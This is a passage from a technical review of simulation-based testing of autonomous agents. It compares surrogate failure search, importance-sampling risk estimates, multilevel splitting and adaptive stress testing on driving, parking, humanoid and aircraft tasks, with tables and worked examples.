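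DreamTest learned from richer data than the rival surrogates, which had only configurations and outcomes, and that alone might explain its lead. To check, the researchers removed the imagined episodes and had a simple classifier read the trained world model's summary of the configuration instead. On the labels in the log, the score fell from 0.156 to 0.121 in parking and from 0.393 to 0.177 in driving, but hardly changed on the humanoid (0.210 to 0.205). In parking, the reduced version still beat INDAGO's network (0.074), so the richer data helped even without imagined episodes. In driving, it scored below INDAGO's 0.213, so DreamTest's whole lead there came from the imagined episodes. A humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it will fall, which would explain why imagining episodes added so little.

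The imagined episodes don't need to be accurate in detail. Imagined cars sometimes keep driving past the point where the real car crashes, which lowers the scores but can leave their order unchanged.

### Fifty simulator runs for each method

In the main comparison, each method proposed 50 configurations, and Xu and colleagues ran the finished agent once on each. They counted a failure as new only if its configuration didn't match a failure in the training log, and they repeated everything ten times. The table gives the average number of new failures per 50 runs. For each type of surrogate, it shows the result from the search that did best on that task.

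| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, ten models | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best rival, ten models | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| DreamTest, one model | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Best rival, one model | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| INDAGO-NEXUS | 5.7 | not tested | not tested |
| MDPFuzz, with / without coverage guide | 0.5 / 0.7 | at most 4.0 | at most 0.7 |
| Random testing, measured | 0.5 | at most 4.0 | at most 0.7 |
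| Random testing, expected from the failure rate | 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Replay of training failures | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ten-model DreamTest's lead over the best rival is statistically significant in parking (p = 0.019) and driving (p = 0.005), but not on the humanoid (p = 0.10). The paper's text gives 10.8 for the best single rival on the humanoid, but its table lists the polynomial at 11.7. Replay scores zero by definition, because every configuration it runs is already logged as a failure.

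Averaging ten models also helped INDAGO's network a lot. With genetic search in parking, it raised the number of new failures found from 5.4 to 11.2. INDAGO-NEXUS, which adds a second objective but uses a single copy of the same network, found 5.7. (The paper misleadingly lists INDAGO-NEXUS among the methods without a surrogate.) Averaging therefore helped more than the second objective, at least for the number of new failures.

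No search method was best on every task. With ten DreamTest models, hill climbing was best in parking, but in driving it found only 4.7 new failures, compared with 12.2 for ranking. A tester with a new agent doesn't know in advance which method will work best. On this evidence, ranking is a safe choice, because with it the ten-model DreamTest beat every rival ensemble on all three tasks. It found 6.6, 21.5 and 12.2 new failures, while INDAGO's network found 2.7, 14.3 and 6.4.

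### How much better than random testing

The last column of the table doesn't match the failure rate in the log. When the researchers re-ran driving configurations from the log, the agent failed on 12.8% of them, so 50 random runs should produce about 6.4 failures. Random testing found at most 0.7 on average. The gap is too large to be chance, because over all ten repetitions, or 500 runs, a 12.8% rate would produce about 64 failures, and random testing found no more than 7. The logged tracks and the random ones may have come from different distributions. Biagiola and Tonella also found only about one failure in 100 random driving configurations, although their agent may have been different and their rule for counting a failure was stricter. Xu and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

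Going by the failure rates, the best DreamTest ensemble found about 21 times as many failures as random testing in parking, 6.5 times as many on the humanoid and 1.9 times as many in driving. The gain shrinks as failures become more common, as it eventually must, because the limit of 1/p also applies here and caps the gain at about 71 in parking, 15 on the humanoid and 8 in driving. By the same measure, several searches in driving did no better than random testing. Ten copies of INDAGO's network found 6.4 new failures with ranking and 5.5 with genetic search, and DreamTest found 3.8 with genetic search.

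If the measured result for random testing is the right baseline, DreamTest's 12.2 failures in driving are more than 17 times as many as random testing found, and nearly every surrogate search beats it. The measured result is the fairer baseline for ranking if the ranked pool of tracks came from the same generator as the random tests. Settling which baseline is right would require running a few hundred tracks from that pool without ranking them.

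The MDPFuzz result has a different limitation. A fuzzer learns from its own runs, and 50 runs give it little to learn from. The comparison shows that fuzzing is a poor choice for a very small budget, but it provides little evidence about larger ones.

### Labels that no longer hold

Earlier comparisons of surrogates treated the outcomes in the training log as ground truth, so they had the same weakness as INDAGO's precision and recall figures. A surrogate could score well by predicting the failures of a weaker agent.

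Xu and colleagues measured the problem by re-running more than 20,000 logged configurations. In parking, 71 of the logged failures became passes and 20 passes became failures, which cut the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. On the humanoid, the rate barely moved, from 7.0% to 6.6%, but 439 failures became passes and 406 passes became failures. Judging from these counts, more than half of the configurations on which the humanoid fell in the re-run had been logged as passes. In driving, the share was about 44%.

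Because each re-run was a single episode, some of these changes are due to chance rather than outdated labels. Running each configuration several times would separate the two causes.

In this case, DreamTest had the highest average with both the old and new labels. But a difference of a few hundredths between two surrogates on old labels is weak evidence that one is better at predicting the finished agent's failures. Scoring surrogates on outcomes from the finished agent would fix this, even if they have to learn from older outcomes.

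### Failures the tester already knew about

When a search starts from a configuration that the agent failed on in training, the surrogate may already score that configuration close to 1. Few changes will then raise the score, so the search may return the original configuration or a trivial variation of it. When the agent fails on the result, a simple count of failures will include it as a new discovery.

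DreamTest's genetic search in driving is an extreme case. On average, 36.8 of its 50 proposals made the agent fail, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of failures in the log. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the surrogate identified the region around a known crash so accurately that the search stayed there. Less accurate surrogates gave noisier scores, which may have helped the search move away.

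The failure counts exclude exact copies but can still include near-duplicates. Two configurations count as the same only if all their numbers agree to four decimal places, so two failing humanoid poses count separately even if they differ only by a thousandth of a radian in one joint. This makes the counts for genetic search and hill climbing on the humanoid hard to interpret. Ranking is less affected because it draws a fresh pool of configurations.

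To see whether the new failures were really different, the researchers grouped them by what the agent did, such as the path of the car or the height of the humanoid's torso over time, and counted how many groups each method reached. This count depends on how many groups there are, because two suitable failures are enough to reach both of two groups, but 12 failures can reach at most 12 of 40. The researchers therefore repeated the count for every number of groups from 2 to 40, using the same groups for all methods. In parking and on the humanoid, DreamTest with ranking reached the most groups for almost every number of groups. In driving, some rivals reached more when the groups were few and broad. DreamTest's genetic search reached only 1.1 groups per repetition there, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

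Even a new group of failures may not come from a new fault. A car may leave the road on the left and on the right for the same reason, which developers discover only by investigating.

### Equal runs, unequal hours

Comparing the methods at 50 runs each leaves out the time spent training models and searching. Xu and colleagues say that they count failures per run, not per hour, but they also report these times. Training one DreamTest model takes about 20 minutes for parking or the humanoid and an hour for driving, while INDAGO's network takes less than ten minutes. Training an ensemble takes ten times as long unless the models train in parallel. Searching by ranking 3,000 configurations takes about 30 seconds, but searching by hill climbing took 30 to 40 hours in driving because the program kept failing to build a valid road close to the one it started from.

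Whether the training pays off depends on how long a simulator run takes. Let T be the training time, t the length of one run, p the agent's failure rate and k the number of failures the surrogate search finds in n runs. In the same total time, random testing gets through n + T/t runs and finds p(n + T/t) failures. The surrogate search therefore comes out ahead only if

t > pT / (k − pn).

The table applies this to the DreamTest results for a single batch of 50 runs. It leaves out tuning and search time, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher.

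| | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Humanoid | 8 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Driving, if 12.8% of random runs fail | 6 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Driving, if 1.4% of random runs fail | 7 seconds | 44 seconds |

In driving, a full batch with ranking took 25 to 30 minutes, or about half a minute per run. At the lower failure rate, training a single model saves time overall, but training ten takes slightly more time than it saves in the first batch. At the higher rate, random testing is much faster. The tester trains the models only once per agent, so a second equally productive batch would halve these break-even thresholds. The thresholds also matter less outside the simulator, where each run requires far more resources.

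None of these figures include the episodes needed to produce the training logs, because the experiments started with those logs already available. Lin and colleagues point out that INDAGO depends on a log of training episodes and their outcomes, and DreamTest also needs a record of every step. A tester who receives only the finished agent would have to run thousands of episodes to replace this data. Random testing with that many episodes would already have found dozens of failures in any of these three agents.

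## Estimating how often the agent will fail

The ten-model DreamTest found new failures in 29% of its parking runs, although the agent fails on only about 1.4% of ordinary parking configurations. A better search would raise the 29% without any change in the agent, so a tester can't take the agent's failure probability directly from the results of a failure search.

To convert the failure rate in a search into the failure rate under random testing, the tester has to know how much more often the search runs each configuration than random testing does. Nobody can work this out for hill climbing or genetic search. The tester can work it out for the AVF search, but it doesn't help, because the search almost never runs configurations outside the top of its ranking. If a share G of draws from P_X have a lower prediction than x, a search with n candidates runs x n·G^(n−1) times as often as random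 testing does. With n = 1,000, that is 1,000 times as often for the top-rated configurations, but about 5 × 10^297 times less often for one in the middle of the ranking. In practice, the tester will never find failures there.

Risk estimation therefore needs its own rule for choosing tests, one that favours dangerous configurations without abandoning the rest.

### Counting each failure at its proper weight

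In importance sampling, the tester draws configurations from a proposal distribution with density q instead of from P_X, whose density is p_X. A pass counts as zero and a failure counts as W(x) = p_X(x)/q(x). After n episodes, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ W(x_t) c(x_t, Z_t).

If the tester runs some configuration 100 times as often as random testing would, a failure on it counts as a hundredth of a failure. The average value of each term is

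∫ q(x) · [p_X(x)/q(x)] · f(x) dx = ∫ p_X(x) f(x) dx = p,

so the estimate is unbiased. This holds for every q that gives some probability to each configuration on which the agent might fail, however badly the tester chose it. The choice of q affects only how widely the estimates scatter around p.

Random testing takes many episodes when failures are rare because its estimates of the failure rate vary so much. If the agent fails with probability p, an estimate from n random episodes has a relative standard error of √((1 − p)/(np)), so the tester needs about 100/p episodes to bring the error down to 10%. For the median humanoid agent of 2018, that is 11 million episodes.

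### Where the square root comes from

The best q is the one with the least variance. Since the mean of each term is always p, the tester only has to minimise its mean square. The outcome c is 0 or 1, so c² = c, and the mean square is

E[W²c] = ∫ p_X(x)² f(x) / q(x) dx.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(∫ p_X √f dx)² ≤ ∫ (p_X² f / q) dx · ∫ q dx,

and the last integral equals 1 because q is a probability density. No proposal can push the mean square below the left-hand side, and a proposal reaches that limit exactly when

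q(x) ∝ √f(x) · p_X(x).

Uesato and colleagues derive this rule. One way to understand it is that tests are most useful where the outcome is hardest to predict, as measured by its standard deviation, which is about √f for a pass-or-fail outcome with a small failure probability f.

If episodes involve no chance, f is always 0 or 1 and √f equals f. The agent then fails every test, and each test has weight p, so a single test gives the right answer. But the tester has to know p to compute the weight.

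It is tempting to sample in proportion to f when there is chance as well. Then q = f·p_X/p and each failure has weight p/f(x). If f is positive everywhere, the mean square is

∫ (f p_X / p) · (p²/f²) · f dx = p ∫ p_X dx = p.

In random testing every failure has weight 1, so the mean square is also p. The two methods therefore have the same variance, even with a perfect predictor.

The table applies the three rules to the invented agent from earlier sections. Hard configurations make up one draw in a thousand. The agent fails in 10% of episodes on those and in one episode in a million on the easy ones.

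| Tests drawn in proportion to | Share on hard configurations | Weight of a failure on a hard one | Weight of a failure on an easy one | Variance per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_X (random testing) | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 0.000101 |
| √f · p_X | 24% | 0.0042 | 1.3 | 0.0000017 |
| f · p_X | 99% | 0.0010 | 101 | 0.000101 |

The square-root rule cuts the variance 59-fold, so 10% accuracy takes about 17,000 episodes instead of 990,000. It still puts three quarters of the tests on easy configurations, where the agent almost never fails. If a tester runs too few tests there, the rare failure gets a very large weight, as the last row shows.

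Variance can be misleading, though. Under the f rule, a failure on an easy configuration turns up about once in 100 million tests. In nearly every set of 1,000 tests, the tester would see about 99 failures, all on hard configurations, and get an estimate within about 20% of the true failure rate. The square-root rule would produce about 24 failures and a larger typical error. A tester who wants a rough figure and trusts the predictor may therefore prefer an exponent above ½. Uesato and colleagues leave the exponent, α, adjustable and suggest a larger value if the predictor overestimates the risk and a smaller one if it underestimates it.

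### From a predictor to an estimate

The true f is unknown, so the tester uses the AVF's prediction f̂, which comes from a network trained on the failures of weaker versions of the agent. The procedure is:

1. Draw a configuration x from P_X.
2. Accept it with probability f̂(x)^α. If it isn't accepted, draw again.
3. Run the agent on the accepted configuration and record c/f̂(x)^α, which is 0 after a pass.
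4. Repeat until the budget of episodes runs out, and average the recorded values.
5. Average f̂(x)^α over a much larger number of fresh draws from P_X, without running the agent on them.
6. Multiply the two averages.

In the invented example with α = ½, the program draws about 760 configurations for each one it accepts. The rejected configurations need only a prediction each, so drawing them takes little compute as long as predictions are much faster than episodes.

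If every prediction is too high by the same factor, the error cancels in step 6. Errors in the ratios between predictions leave the estimate unbiased but increase its scatter, sometimes enormously.

### When the predictor calls a dangerous region safe

Suppose the hard configurations fall into two equally common groups, A and B, and the agent fails 10% of the time on both. The predictor is right about A but gives B the same low failure probability as the easy configurations. With the square-root rule, only one test in 2,300 lands in B, and the agent fails only a tenth of those. A failure in B has a weight of about 1.16, compared with 0.0037 for one in A.

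In 96% of all sets of 1,000 tests, the tester sees no failures in B and about 14 in A, which gives an estimate of about 0.00005, half the true value. In most of the remaining 4%, a single failure in B raises the estimate to about 0.0012, 12 times the true value. The estimates average out to p, as they should in theory, but hardly any single estimate is close to it. The reduction in variance falls from 59-fold to less than twofold.

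The usual error bar does not reveal the problem either. A tester who sees only the 14 failures in A calculates a standard error of about 27% of the estimate, but the true value is almost four standard errors from the estimate. If the predictor gives B a risk of exactly zero, the procedure never accepts a configuration from B, which also biases the estimate.

*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) reports a similar result for a controller that keeps a pendulum upright against random pushes. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but a version of the cross-entropy method learned to sample pushes in only one direction. Over ten trials, its estimates of the failure probability averaged 54% too low with a spread of only 5 percentage points, so repeating the estimate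 would have made a tester more confident in the wrong number.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the danger and mention two things that reduce it. A predictor trained on weaker agents usually overestimates the risk. Their humanoid predictor also compares each pose with the 32 most similar ones in the log, and its output moves towards 50% if none of them is close, so unfamiliar poses get tested. Neither helps with a dangerous configuration that closely resembles familiar safe ones.

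Their safeguard is to run random testing in parallel. If the random tests produce several failures, the tester uses the fraction of random episodes that failed as the estimate. Otherwise, the tester uses the importance-sampling estimate. As in the mixed failure search, this at most doubles the number of episodes, but the estimate can still be too low when the budget is small. In the example above, 1,000 random tests have only a 10% chance of producing at least one failure. If they all pass, the 3/n bound limits p to 0.3%, which is 60 times the typical faulty estimate.

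### The gain in risk estimation

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needs before its estimate is within a factor of three of the true failure probability in 95% of repetitions. They took the true probability from separate random tests, 5 million for driving and 20 million for the humanoid.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with the AVF | 750 | 15,000 |
| Episodes with random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
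| Gain in risk estimation | 15-fold | 34-fold |
| Gain in failure search | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |

A humanoid episode takes about 2.5 seconds, so 15,000 episodes take ten and a half hours and 510,000 take 15 days. Random testing needed nearly twice as many episodes as training the agent did.

The gain is much smaller than in failure search. For the humanoid, this is because the AVF method needs far more episodes to estimate the failure rate than to find one failure. Random testing needed 110,000 episodes on average to find one failure and 510,000, or 4.6 times as many, to estimate the rate within a factor of three. That fits the theory, because with 4.6 failures expected, there is about a 5.6% chance of seeing one or none, which would make the estimate too low. The AVF search needed 33 episodes to find one failure, but the estimate took 15,000, or about 450 times as many.

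A failure search can run every test where the predicted risk is highest. An estimate of the failure rate also has to include moderately dangerous configurations, because they may be numerous enough to cause a large share of the failures. In the invented example, the agent fails in one of every 16 tests chosen by the AVF search with 1,000 candidates, but in only one of every 42 chosen by the square-root rule. Errors in the ratios between predicted risks also make the estimate worse wherever they occur in the ranking, while a search depends only on the top.

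Uesato and colleagues take the result as evidence that the AVF tests reach all kinds of failure. They argue that the variance would become very large if the method badly undersampled some of them. But the tolerance was a factor of three, so an estimator that never found a region causing half of all failures would settle at half the true failure probability and still count as correct. The AVF also kept a clear advantage at tighter and looser tolerances, which makes a missed region that large less likely.

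### Choosing among 50 agents

A developer often has several saved versions of an agent and wants to deploy the most reliable one. Uesato and colleagues compared the same 50 versions of the humanoid agent whose reliability rose and fell during training. At each point in the evaluation, they selected the version with the lowest estimated failure probability so far.

After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 versions had not failed once. If spread evenly, that is 10,000 episodes per version, which is very few for agents that fail once in 100,000. The developer would have had to pick one of the 36 at random. The AVF estimator soon produced failures in the weak versions and led to a choice more than three times as reliable. The paper calls this factor conservative, partly because it uses a cautious figure for the two versions that never failed.

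When the developer picks the version with the lowest estimated failure probability p, that estimate is probably too low, because picking the lowest of several noisy estimates favours those that err on the low side. The version may also have been picked because it fails in ways the predictor doesn't recognise. The developer should therefore estimate its p again with new episodes, including some chosen at random.

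### Learning the proposal from near misses

The AVF method needs a training log that includes failures. A tester who has no such log but does have a graded measure of danger can score each run and use the scores to guide the search toward failures.

In adaptive importance sampling, the tester improves the proposal in rounds. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used the cross-entropy method to do this for a neural network that steers a car from camera images on a simulated motorway. It measured danger by the shortest time to collision during a run. As in the search version of the method, each round fits the next proposal to the most dangerous 1–20% of runs. To estimate risk, the tester also weights each of these runs by p_X/q, so that the proposal comes to resemble the failures that would occur in ordinary traffic,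 not just the most extreme ones. After the last round, the tester draws new runs from the best proposal and uses them to compute the weighted estimate.

The configuration included the other cars' starting positions and speeds and their drivers' behaviour. O'Kelly and colleagues trained networks to imitate human drivers recorded on real motorways, then sampled variations of those networks. They estimated the probability of a crash because any driving policy can crash if someone else drives into it, so showing that a crash is possible is uninformative. They also stress that the estimate is only as reliable as the model of ordinary traffic used to produce it.

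The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing, and its advantage grew as the events became rarer. The gain in accuracy may be smaller, because events with very unequal weights provide less information than the same number of equally weighted events.

Adaptive importance sampling doesn't work well when the tester can see only whether the agent passed or failed, so Uesato and colleagues didn't try it on the humanoid.

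Multilevel splitting, a family of methods that includes subset simulation, also uses a graded measure but doesn't need a formula for the proposal. It breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. The chance that a car comes within a centimetre of a wall, for example, is the chance that it comes within a metre, times the chance that it comes within ten centimetres given that it came within a metre, and so on. Corso and colleagues give an adaptive version:

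1. Draw N configurations from P_X and run the agent on each.
2. Sort the runs by danger and set the first level so that the most dangerous tenth lies beyond it.
3. Discard the other runs and copy the survivors until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a number of small random changes. Accept changes at a rate that respects P_X, and only if the run stays beyond the current level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the level reaches actual failure, then multiply the fractions that survived each time.

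If p is 1 in 100,000, five levels are enough. With N = 1,000 and ten changes per copy, the procedure takes about 41,000 episodes. If the random changes make the copies practically independent, the relative standard error is about 21%. Random testing would need 2.2 million episodes for the same accuracy.

According to Corso and colleagues, splitting works better in many dimensions than the cross-entropy method, and researchers have used it on driving policies with many parameters. Like other methods that follow a graded score, splitting can miss isolated failures because it discards the runs near them in the first round. The basic version also assumes that the configuration fully determines the score. When episodes involve chance, the tester has to treat the random events as part of the configuration, which requires a simulator that allows it.

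### Estimating from a map of the failure region

If each run is expensive and a configuration has only two or three numbers, the tester can map where the system fails and then calculate p from the map. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, do this with a Gaussian process, the model used in Bayesian optimisation. It learns from passes and failures alone, so it needs no graded measure. In every round the program picks three new tests:

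- one where the model is most uncertain;
- one on the predicted boundary between passing and failing, where the predicted risk is 50%;
- one drawn from the predicted failure region in proportion to p_X.

The first two choices favour likely configurations in the early rounds and give less weight to likelihood later. If the system is deterministic, the program finally evaluates the model on a grid of 500 × 500 points and computes the p_X-weighted share of points that the model classifies as failures.

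An experiment with two separate square failure regions and a budget of 90 runs shows why one criterion isn't enough. When the program tested only on the boundary, it refined one region and missed the other, and its estimate was off by 94%. Sampling only from the predicted failure region gave an error of 22%. Combining all three criteria reduced the error to 3.6%, but exploration alone, which chooses uncertain points, did almost as well, with 4.4%. Exploration therefore accounted for most of the accuracy of the probability estimate, while the other two criteria mainly helped to find more failures and more likely ones.

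Moss and colleagues also tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images during a landing approach. Each configuration specified the glide angle and the distance to the runway. In 999 simulated images, the program found 571 missed detections, compared with about 6 expected from random testing. The estimated failure probability was 0.58% and settled after just over 400 images. They report that their method is supplementing the certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

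The AVF only affects which tests are run, and the failure probability is then estimated from the agent's real outcomes. Here the estimate comes from the model's classification of the grid points, so if the model misses a failure region, the estimate will be too low, and adding grid points won't help. Moss and colleagues didn't know the runway detector's true failure probability. But at the estimated rate, 20,000 random images would contain about 116 failures, enough to check the estimate to within about 10%.

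For systems whose outcomes depend partly on chance, the estimate is the weighted number of failures among the real outcomes, divided by the sum of the weights. It has a small bias that disappears as the number of runs grows. In a test on a simulated agent configured by a single number, with a failure probability of 0.041%, about 9% of the chosen runs failed.

The main limit is dimension, because a grid with 500 points for each of the racing task's 12 numbers would need more than 10^32 points in total.

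### Changing the odds during the episode

Some of the randomness that the earlier methods leave in Z comes from events a simulator can control, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. A tester can make the harmful events more frequent at every step and correct for this with a weight. Each episode's weight is a product with one factor per step. In an episode of 200 steps, making each disturbance 5% more likely makes the whole sequence about 17,000 times more likely. Small errors in the proposal therefore multiply, and a few episodes can dominate the estimate.

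A good proposal has to take the situation into account. A gust from the left may be harmless on a straight road and disastrous in a bend. If the simulator is otherwise deterministic, the best choice in state s is to draw disturbance x with probability

q(x | s) = p(x | s) · P_fail(s′) / P_fail(s),

where s′ is the state that x leads to and P_fail is the chance of an eventual failure from a given state. There is no square root because the tester now controls all of the chance. Corso and colleagues describe ways to approximate P_fail step by step, but according to Delecki and colleagues this approach has been limited to small sets of discrete states.

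Delecki and colleagues instead train a network that takes the current state and outputs a distribution of disturbances. The program starts with a set of simulated episodes and repeatedly generates new ones using disturbances drawn from the network. A new episode replaces an old one with a probability that depends on how natural it is and how close it came to failure. Near misses count here too, because hardly any of the first episodes contain a failure. The program then trains the network to produce disturbances like those in the current set. In the pendulum example, the network learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, which covers both kinds of fall.

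They compared four methods with 50,000 simulated episodes per estimate. The table shows the average error over ten trials, as a percentage of the true p.

| | Pendulum | Car at a crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate, 1 in | 51,000 | 17,000 | 45,000 | 15,000 |
| Random testing | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
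| Proposal trained by reinforcement learning | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| Delecki and colleagues' method | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The "true" rates come from 10 million random episodes. The pendulum failed in only about 196 of them, so its rate has a standard error of 7%. The 6% error in the first column is therefore about as small as this comparison could detect. At least three of the four systems are conventional controllers, not trained agents, though the method treats either kind as a black box. It still needs access to the simulator at every step and a graded measure of failure.

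Other drivers are also a source of chance that a tester can influence. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the cars around the tested vehicle to create dangerous situations more often than normal traffic does. Learning this from complete drives is difficult because most are uneventful. Mcity, the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, explains that the team removed long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and kept the moments that demand a reaction, such as another driver running a red light. This also helps with the product of weights, because steps outside those moments contribute a factor of 1 as long as the surrounding cars drive normally during them.

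Feng and colleagues report that their environment makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. O'Kelly and colleagues report a gain of only 2 to 20 times, but the scenarios and measures of efficiency differ, and rarer crashes leave more room for improvement. Feng and colleagues also tested their method with a real car running the Autoware driving software on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic around it.

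## Searching over what happens during an episode

A car that passes every test with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb may still hit one who starts to cross, hesitates and turns back. In deployment, gusts of wind and sensor errors occur while the agent is running, and other drivers and opponents often respond to what it does. A search that sets only the starting configuration leaves these events to chance or a fixed script, so it can't time a disturbance for when the agent is least able to cope.

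In principle, a tester could write the whole sequence of events into the configuration. In a crosswalk test described below, each pedestrian needs six numbers per time step and an episode lasts up to 100 steps, so two pedestrians would need up to 1,200 numbers. An adversary that acts step by step has an easier task because it can react to what the agent does and only has to choose what to do next, for example once it has brought the car too close to the pedestrian.

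### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary is the learner. At each step the adversary observes the state s of the simulator, such as the positions and speeds of all the cars, and chooses a disturbance x. The simulator applies it, the tested agent acts, and the adversary receives a reward.

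The adversary looks for the most likely failure, because finding just any crash reveals little when other drivers can always cause one. The tester therefore supplies a model p(x | s) of how likely each disturbance is, and the adversary maximises

∏ p(x_t | s_t), on condition that the episode ends in a failure.

Its reward has three parts:

- ln p(x | s) at every step before the end;
- a bonus R_E if the episode ends in a failure;
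- a penalty −d if it doesn't, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the episode was from failure.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the failure with the highest total reward is also the most likely failure.

### What happens without the likelihood term

Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, tested a simulated car that turns left across traffic. Every 0.18 seconds, the other driver does one of seven things:

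| Disturbance | Probability per step |
|---|---|
| None | 0.976 |
| Moderate braking | 0.01 |
| Moderate acceleration | 0.01 |
| Hard braking | 0.001 |
| Hard acceleration | 0.001 |
| Switching the indicator on or off | 0.001 |
| Changing the decision to turn | 0.001 |

Suppose two ten-step sequences both end in a crash. In the first, the other driver accelerates moderately once. In the second, the driver accelerates hard three times and flicks the indicator twice. The first sequence has a probability of about 0.008, and the second about 9 × 10^−16. A search for any failure would not favor the first, but with the likelihood term, the first scores −4.8 and the second −34.7 before the bonus.

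The bonus has to be large enough to make a crash score higher than a near miss. If the other driver does nothing unusual and the cars miss each other by 3 metres, the adversary scores about −3.2. Without a bonus, it would choose this near miss over the crash, which scores −4.8, but with R_E = 100 it would choose the crash.

The experiment compared ordinary random testing, random testing that chose uniformly among the seven disturbances, and dynamic programming. Dynamic programming works backwards from crashes to calculate the chance of failure from each state, then uses the rule from the previous section to favour harmful disturbances.

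| Method | Crashes per 1,000 runs | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8 | −0.31 |
| Uniform choice | 50 | −5.29 |
| Dynamic programming | 167 | −0.66 |

The log-likelihoods appear to be averages per step, since uniform choice among these disturbances would give −5.27. If so, a typical ten-step crash from uniform choice is more than 10^21 times less likely than one from random testing. Uniform choice found six times as many crashes, but in them the driver brakes, accelerates, flicks the indicator or changes their mind almost five times a second.

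Dynamic programming found more crashes and more believable ones. In a version with four other cars, one car signalled a turn but drove straight on, and the tested car turned across its path. Real drivers sometimes signal without turning, so developers would want to know about this failure.

The ranking of failures depends on the disturbance model, and Corso and colleagues chose the probabilities in the table without driving data. The most likely single sequence also may not belong to the most common kind of failure. If one kind has a single sequence with probability 1 in 10,000, and another has 1,000 sequences with probability 1 in a million each, the search returns the first kind, although the second is ten times as common.

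### Tree search on random seeds

Some simulators hide their state and don't let the adversary set individual disturbances. Lee and colleagues had this problem with a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, because they received it as a sealed program. Their adversary instead chooses the random seed for each step. A seed always produces the same disturbance from the same state, so the adversary can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led there.

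They search the sequences of seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which works like this:

1. Start at the beginning of the episode and follow the tree of seeds tried so far. At each point, take the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the average total reward that followed this seed, N is the number of visits to the point, and n is the number of times the search chose the seed there. The second term favours seeds that the search has rarely tried.
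2. If the number of seeds tried at a point is below kN^α, try a new random one instead. With the paper's settings, k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a point has about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
3. On reaching a point outside the tree, add it and finish the episode with random seeds.
4. Update Q along the path, keep a record of the best episode so far, and repeat.

The search controlled how the pilots flew when they weren't following an instruction. It found a near mid-air collision from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Random testing with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft situations. As in any failure search, the 18% isn't a failure rate, and the starting situations were already likely to end badly. In one of the three-aircraft failures, all three aircraft received instructions to climb at the same rate, so they gained no vertical separation.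 The developers already knew of this problem.

Other collisions required a pilot to make a sudden, aggressive manoeuvre. Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator leaves out the early traffic alerts that would have warned the pilots.

### Tree search against a neural adversary

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared two adversaries, one using tree search and the other a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Each adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors, while the tested car followed simple rules for approaching a crosswalk. The neural network took as input the pedestrians' positions and speeds relative to the car.

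| | Tree search, steps per run | Tree search, steps as reported | Neural adversary, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the lane | 4.9 million | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, starting farther away | 18,500 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1.61 billion | 1 million |

The paper claims that the neural adversary needed less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search did, but by its own figures the share was 43% in the second scenario. The paper also multiplies tree search's average step count over 100 runs by 100, which it justifies as the effort needed for confidence in the results. A single tree search in the second scenario reached a collision in about one forty-third of the steps that the neural adversary used.

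There is better evidence that the neural adversary finds likelier failures. It earned a higher reward than tree search in all three scenarios (−62, −1.7 and −52, compared with −71, −15 and −104), even after the researchers removed the sensor errors from the tree-search results. The neural adversary can control each random number in a step separately, while tree search chooses a seed that fixes them all. If a seed moves one pedestrian usefully and the other strangely, tree search has to accept both movements.

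Tree search remains useful for black-box software because it only requires control of the random seed. Researchers have also used other search methods. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) lists go-explore, which returns to promising situations and explores from there. Work on adaptive stress testing continues, and *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the method for use on ships.

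In two of the three crosswalk scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so the designers had nothing to fix. In the third, the car ignored a pedestrian until that person stepped into the road, which is a fault in the car. A likelihood term can't separate these two kinds of collision, since people do sometimes walk into cars. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the tested car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of responsibility.

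### An adversary in the car ahead

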